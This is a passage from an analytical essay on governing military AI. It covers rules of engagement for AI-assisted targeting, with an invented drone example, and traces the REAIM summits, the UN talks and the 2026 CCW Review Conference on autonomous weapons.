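ROE can limit an AI system to a geographical zone or a list of tasks. They can set time checks, name targets that it may or may not engage, and prescribe direct, shared or supervisory control. They can require the system to flag unexpected events and the operator to inform a superior or ask for permission. Vestner would also use them to specify when a commander must seek legal advice and when a changed algorithm needs a new legal review.

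In 2021 Vestner wrote of zones and tasks in which *systems* are authorised to act, and imagined programming the rules into them. In the 2024 version, *operators* are authorised to use the systems. The change is small but useful, because it leaves a person answerable for staying within the limits even if the software also enforces them.

Liivoja's work gives this approach some support. After more than a decade of debate about autonomous weapons, states have not agreed on what timing, level and quality of human involvement the law requires. Liivoja suspects that no statement of these requirements could be both practical and valid for all AI systems, because they depend on the system and its surroundings. If so, the details have to come from rules for particular systems and missions, and ROE are an obvious place for them.

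### An invented example

Suppose an army flies a surveillance drone whose software proposes targets for artillery. The government has adopted NATO's principles for responsible AI, so people must remain responsible for the system and be able to switch it off. But the principles don't include instructions for the operator on a particular mission.

The army's doctrine narrows things down for all operations: software may never propose individual people as targets, and a person must decide on every attack. The ROE for this mission then add the following limits:

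- The drone may propose only guns and military trucks, in a strip 12 kilometres deep along the front.
- The operator must study live video for at least 90 seconds before passing on a proposal, which lapses after ten minutes.
- If there are civilians or a house within 300 metres, the decision goes to the brigade commander, who must consult a legal adviser.
- If engineers teach the software to recognise a new kind of object, that function stays off until lawyers have reviewed it.

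At two in the morning the drone flags a truck parked beside a farmhouse as a target. The operator sees a light in a window and refers the case to the brigade. While the commander and the legal adviser discuss it, the truck drives away along an empty road. Twelve minutes have passed, so the flag has expired and the operator must study the truck again before anyone can fire. This is sensible, because the driver may have picked up the family from the farmhouse.

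At 90 seconds each, one operator can check 40 proposals an hour. If the software produces 120, the army needs three operators or a limit on the number of proposals. Otherwise the operator will start to skip checks, and the proposals will work as orders, as Vestner feared. A commander with authority to change the time per check could also cut it to 30 seconds, which would let one operator check all 120. The ROE would still require a human check, but it would be much less useful.

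### What rules of engagement cannot settle

The flexibility that Vestner values is therefore also a weakness. ROE are national instruments unless allies agree on common ones, so two armies could use the same drone under different limits. Governments often keep their ROE secret, which prevents opponents from exploiting them but also stops outsiders from checking them. A commander can also relax limits that another commander with the same authority has tightened.

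The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Schiff introduced in June, would write many of the same limits into statute instead of ROE. Weapons that use AI to recommend or engage targets would have to stay within a designated time, area and set of targets. A designated commander would have to carry out an independent review before the system materially expanded the targets or area. The bill would also require weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles, and would require 30 days' public notice of any revision to them. Such a law would be much harder to relax than ROE. Someone would still have to choose the time, area and targets for each mission, so the law would complement Vestner's proposal rather than replace it.

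In their study of British defence, Sari and Evans want the Ministry of Defence to treat law and ethics as distinct and to work out what the law demands. The law and ethics section of the ministry's main directive on dependable AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and only three on law. Their test case is a scenario from a government laboratory, in which a commander follows an AI system's advice and orders an urgent strike. The system had relied on flawed data about civilian movements, and the strike causes excessive harm. In its commentary, the laboratory asks whether the commander or the developers are responsible, and says that AI should support human judgement and not replace it.

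For Sari and Evans, the legal question is whether the commander had good reason to rely on the advice and considered other available information. A commander who failed either test broke the law, whether the machine "supported" or "replaced" anyone's judgement. This legal duty is a problem for Vestner's claim that ROE are good because they are holistic, since a commander under pressure may not know which limits a superior can waive when legal, ethical and political limits appear in one document. In the drone example, the government could drop the 300-metre rule, but nobody could waive the duty to verify the target. ROE for AI should mark which limits the law requires.

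ROE also come late in a system's life. The imagined system did not highlight uncertainty in its data, and no instruction to the operator could have made it do so. Staff could have reviewed all the intelligence themselves, but Sari and Evans point out that this would have slowed the process to human speed and removed much of the reason for using AI. They want the ministry to give companies detailed legal requirements early, because firms now develop many systems before any government has asked for them. The American memorandum calls for new models to reach users within 30 days of public release, so any required legal review of new features would have to keep to that schedule or delay the updates.

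The hardest question, how much human control to require, comes before anyone drafts the ROE. Vestner writes that public policies endorse meaningful human control without specifying what it means, and that ROE and directives can fill the gap. They can specify, say, 90 seconds of video, but a legal adviser who drafts them needs some basis for choosing 90 seconds over 10. Liivoja's legal minimum is that people must exercise whatever control they need to comply with their obligations. A government that wants more than this has to set that as policy. Otherwise, the drafters of each mission's rules will decide, probably in secret and with the needs of that mission foremost in their minds.

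## The REAIM summits and the United Nations talks

Governments could agree on some of these limits instead of leaving them to whoever drafts a mission's rules. Since 2023 they have discussed military AI at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and, increasingly, at the United Nations. Vestner has followed the talks in four articles for Just Security, an American website on law and security. In the first he hoped the summits would start a worldwide process, and by the fourth he wanted the UN to host one.

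### The Hague, 2023

The earlier talks took place in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Its 2019 guiding principles were not binding, and it made little progress towards a ban.

The Netherlands wanted talks that covered more than autonomous weapons and included companies and researchers. About 2,000 people came to the REAIM summit it held with South Korea in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The public could attend about 25 panels, including one on swarming that GCSP organised and Vestner joined. Eighty states took part in a closed meeting. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

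Fifty-seven states, including the United States and China, endorsed a Call to Action, which asked for further dialogue and the sharing of good practice. Vestner and Juliette François-Blouin assessed it in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published in Just Security. They found it unspecific and cautious but politically significant, because it committed a large group of governments to keeping the subject on the international agenda. They thought this might lead to industry standards, national regulations and eventually legally or politically binding instruments. They were less sure who would take part, since Western states and their partners were driving the process, and Brazil, India and South Africa had attended without endorsing the Call.

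The United States used the summit to present its own Political Declaration, with 12 guidelines much more specific than the Call. For example, states were to conduct legal reviews and have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of weapons. By September 2024, 54 states had signed. They held one plenary meeting and set up working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight, but the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025.

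Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons thought both documents far too weak. In *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?*, written before the second summit, Stop Killer Robots pointed out that Israel had already used a system in Gaza that suggested people to attack. The campaign wanted states to say whether this was acceptable and what would count as "responsible", and saw little use in the discussions if they could not. It also objected to the prominence of arms and technology companies at the summits, whereas Vestner sees their presence as an advantage because they build the systems. Both views are reasonable, but the summit documents avoid the campaign's question about Gaza.

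### Seoul, 2024

Vestner and Cleobury were fairly hopeful about the second summit, on 9 and 10 September 2024. In *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context*, published in Just Security, they suggested that REAIM might bring together states that disagreed about how to regulate military AI. Thirty-five countries, including China, had already negotiated and agreed the outcome document, the Blueprint for Action. The organisers hoped that Brazil, India and South Africa would join this time.

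More than 60 states, including the United States, endorsed the Blueprint. China did not, although the negotiators had reached agreement. Vestner and Cleobury later explained that China objected mainly to language on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. When the General Assembly voted in 2025 on a resolution about AI in nuclear command systems, every nuclear-armed state, not only China, opposed it or abstained.

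China's refusal did not stop the others, because a REAIM document does not need consensus. Each government decides whether to endorse it. As a result, the documents are easy to produce, but governments can also ignore them without difficulty.

The article's forecast about the UN was more accurate. Vestner and Cleobury expected the hosts to take military AI to the General Assembly that autumn, and the Netherlands and South Korea did so with resolution 79/239. In Seoul, GCSP and the George C. Marshall Center ran a workshop on what happens when AI converges with synthetic biology and neurotechnology.

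### A Coruña, 2026

Vestner and Cleobury expected much less of the third summit, held in Spain on 4 and 5 February 2026. The United States had voted against the military AI resolution at the UN after supporting the previous one, and would not drive the discussions. They thought China was unlikely to take its place. In *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published by Just Security, they concluded that it had become even harder to spread norms worldwide. But they thought the summit could take over some of the practical work of the abandoned US declaration, and suggested a permanent, year-round dialogue between governments, companies and researchers.

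The result was weaker still. When the summit closed, only 35 of the 85 states attending had endorsed the outcome document, Pathways to Action. A few more endorsed it later.

| Summit | Outcome document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
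| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 45 by July | No | No |

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, compared Pathways to Action with the advice of the expert commission that the Netherlands set up after the first summit. Pathways to Action reflected two of the commission's five core recommendations. It left out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a network of experts and the kind of permanent dialogue that Vestner and Cleobury wanted.

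Support may have fallen for several reasons. RSIS mentions lost momentum after organisers postponed the summit from 2025, and worsening relations between Washington and Europe. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, put more weight on the great powers. Governments that are unsure where they stand with Washington hesitate to sign principles it might oppose. The timing fits this explanation, though the delay could have had a similar effect.

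Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to carry on however much the United States and China take part. They see REAIM as a bridge between diplomats, who tend to discuss restrictions, and armed forces, which want to know how to use AI safely. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert wants the same countries to write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons and preserve it until the military powers see its value. Horowitz and Kahn's proposal seems more useful in the near term, because a country can improve its own testing and training without waiting for others.

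### The case for a single UN process

In July 2026 Vestner and Cleobury widened their analysis from the summits to the whole system of talks. The GGE covers only autonomous weapons, and only the CCW's 128 parties can vote there. REAIM covers all military AI but has no authority to adopt law. The General Assembly has passed separate resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI without creating a formal process for either. The Human Rights Council had also asked its Advisory Committee to examine new military technologies, and GCSP lists Vestner among the experts who advised it. He spoke there about responsible AI policies from the standpoint of international law and human rights.

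Vestner and Cleobury argue that this fragmentation scatters effort and risks a loss of momentum. They also warn of fatigue, since states have recently had to attend UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber and outer space. Fatigue is a good reason to merge forums, especially for countries with few diplomats, but it explains less about why states have not agreed. The United States declined to endorse the A Coruña document, voted against the UN resolution and stayed away from the talks that followed, and a single forum would not have changed its position.

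Those talks came from General Assembly resolution 80/58 of 1 December 2025, which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva on the Secretary-General's report on military AI, including proposals for norms and next steps. All member states could take part, along with international organisations, the Red Cross, researchers, campaigners and companies. The only formal product was to be a factual summary for the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The meeting could not adopt rules or set up a new body.

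From 15 to 17 June 2026, participants in the United Nations talks discussed the systems that US forces had used to help find targets in Iran, the risk that faster decisions would lead to escalation, and the danger of AI in nuclear command. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that their suggestions ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus on these proposals but largely agreed that more consultations would be useful.

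Vestner and Cleobury heard that most states wanted a new, universal process at the UN. Many saw an open-ended working group (OEWG), which every member state may join, as the obvious form. Vestner and Cleobury endorse this idea and would have the group study specific aspects of military AI and produce recommendations. Several states suggested confidence-building measures, which reduce mistrust between rivals, or the design of responsible systems.

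A narrow mandate makes sense because ninety states might accept a common format for sharing how they test targeting software long before they agree on how much human control the law requires. But it leaves the question of human control, the most disputed one, to others. GCSP had raised that question at the first GGE session of 2024, where it asked states to clarify the human control needed for autonomous weapons to comply with humanitarian law.

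The working group would also have to share its subject with REAIM. Kenya will host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027, though RSIS had been unsure there would be one. *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026) urges the organisers to stop treating another outcome document as the main goal. They could set up working groups to write guidelines, give companies a permanent place in the talks, or expand regional consultations. Harjani thinks REAIM is better suited than the General Assembly to technical questions such as testing. If so, the UN group should probably concentrate on confidence-building and leave the design of systems to the summits, which engineers attend. Vestner and Cleobury suggest that the Nairobi summit could give countries of the global south better access to the companies that build the technology.

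### What the three powers want

The United States objects to the UN's role itself. It argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would be a gross violation of national sovereignty, and that the resolution could lead to centralised control over its armed forces. Earlier in 2026 it had also opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body of all member states. After that, the commission could meet only informally.

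Russia also voted against the military AI resolution, which the First Committee approved overwhelmingly on 6 November 2025 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Unlike the United States, Russia came to Geneva. It said it could accept a consensus-based dialogue that included all the major powers, but it rejected binding measures. It called REAIM "destructive" and proposed the Disarmament Commission as the venue. Vestner and Cleobury suspect that this proposal was mischievous, because Russia knew the United States had just kept the Commission from meeting formally.

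China voted for the resolution, attended the exchanges and supported a new UN process. It also says it favours a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Vestner and Cleobury expect China to be careful about anything that would limit its own military advantages. Its refusal to endorse the Seoul document, over the issue of nuclear weapons, supports that expectation.

### Consensus or a vote

Vestner and Cleobury leave open how a working group should make decisions. They suggest that a consensus rule could make the United States and Russia more willing to join, since each could block whatever crossed its red lines. The drawback is that every other state could also block what it opposed.

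Suppose the group drafts a recommendation that armed forces report serious AI accidents to one another, and 150 states support it while Russia objects. If the group votes, the recommendation passes, but Russia can ignore it and has little reason to attend if it expects to lose such votes. If the group needs consensus, Russia can attend without risk of being outvoted, but the 150 states must drop the recommendation or weaken it until Russia agrees. The result might be a sentence that "encourages" states to "consider" sharing information "where appropriate", which Russia could satisfy by doing nothing.

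(Vestner and Cleobury say that the General Assembly needs only a simple majority. Article 18 of the UN Charter requires two thirds for recommendations on international peace and security, but 150 votes would be enough under either rule.)

A consensus rule is also unlikely to bring in the United States. Vestner and Cleobury themselves think the current administration would almost certainly not engage directly in any UN process on military AI. The United States opposed putting emerging technologies on the Disarmament Commission's agenda even though the commission already works by consensus. For now, the sponsors would therefore be giving every state a veto mainly to attract Russia, which might well join anyway to monitor the talks.

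### The decisions of autumn 2026

The timing was also a problem because the First Committee would meet in October, before the CCW's Review Conference decided the future of the GGE in November. States could start a new process without knowing whether the GGE would continue, or wait and lose momentum.

On 21 October, ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the UN was launching an initiative on the subject. This may not be the working group that Vestner and Cleobury recommended, which would need a mandate and rules of procedure from the General Assembly. In the First Committee, where no state has a veto, a resolution on autonomous weapons again won wide support, with 163 states backing it according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

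The Review Conference opened on 16 November and tested the consensus rule. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) described how the text changed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of the account relies on corridor talk. The proposal began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all its operative parts in brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", although nobody seemed sure what that was, and then "an instrument containing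 binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both, and both were removed by half past three.

States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms that they agreed to two more years of discussion without committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. The talks continue with the United States and Russia still taking part, but the majority made repeated concessions and still failed to get the word "negotiate" into the text.

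This result counts against a working group that can act only by consensus, though less so if its task is modest. Blocking voluntary advice on testing would do less damage than blocking a treaty, and Russia might have less reason to do it. The General Assembly can also vote on a text after consensus has failed, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty, which Vestner took part in negotiating. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final conference in March 2013, and the General Assembly adopted the treaty by a large majority days later. Russia and China abstained. China joined the treaty in 2020, but Russia has not.

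A working group could therefore seek consensus for a fixed period and then send its draft to the General Assembly for a vote. Russia would expect the vote, so this offer would attract it less than a full veto. It still seems the better option, because the other states could vote on the draft even if Russia refused to compromise. An OEWG of this kind remains a reasonable place to agree on voluntary measures. A consensus-based OEWG would probably fail to produce binding limits on autonomous weapons, as the CCW has.

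Calls for a treaty may now compete with efforts to start a formal process on military AI in general. In February, Vestner and Cleobury predicted in Just Security that if the GGE did not get a full negotiating mandate, there would be loud calls for a treaty through the General Assembly. States would then be unlikely to accept a second formal process on military AI in general. The GGE did not get that mandate, and Løvold already urges states to pursue a treaty outside the CCW. The sponsors of the two efforts may have to merge them or decide which comes first.

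### Whether a process without the major powers is universal

Vestner and Cleobury consider a forum universal if every state can take part, even if some choose not to. The June exchanges met that test without the United States. Although 85 states came to A Coruña, the REAIM summits did not meet it, because the hosts had excluded Russia. This is a sensible test of a forum's legitimacy, because otherwise any large country could discredit a process by refusing to take part.

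It is a poor test of whether the process will change anything. If the working group recommended limits on software that proposes targets and the United States ignored them, American forces could go on using such software as they did in Iran. The recommendations might still affect allies that fight alongside those forces and companies that sell to several governments, and a later administration could adopt them. They would do less to create customary law, because it is hard to show a general practice that states accept as law when some of the countries that use military AI most have rejected the rule or refused to discuss it.
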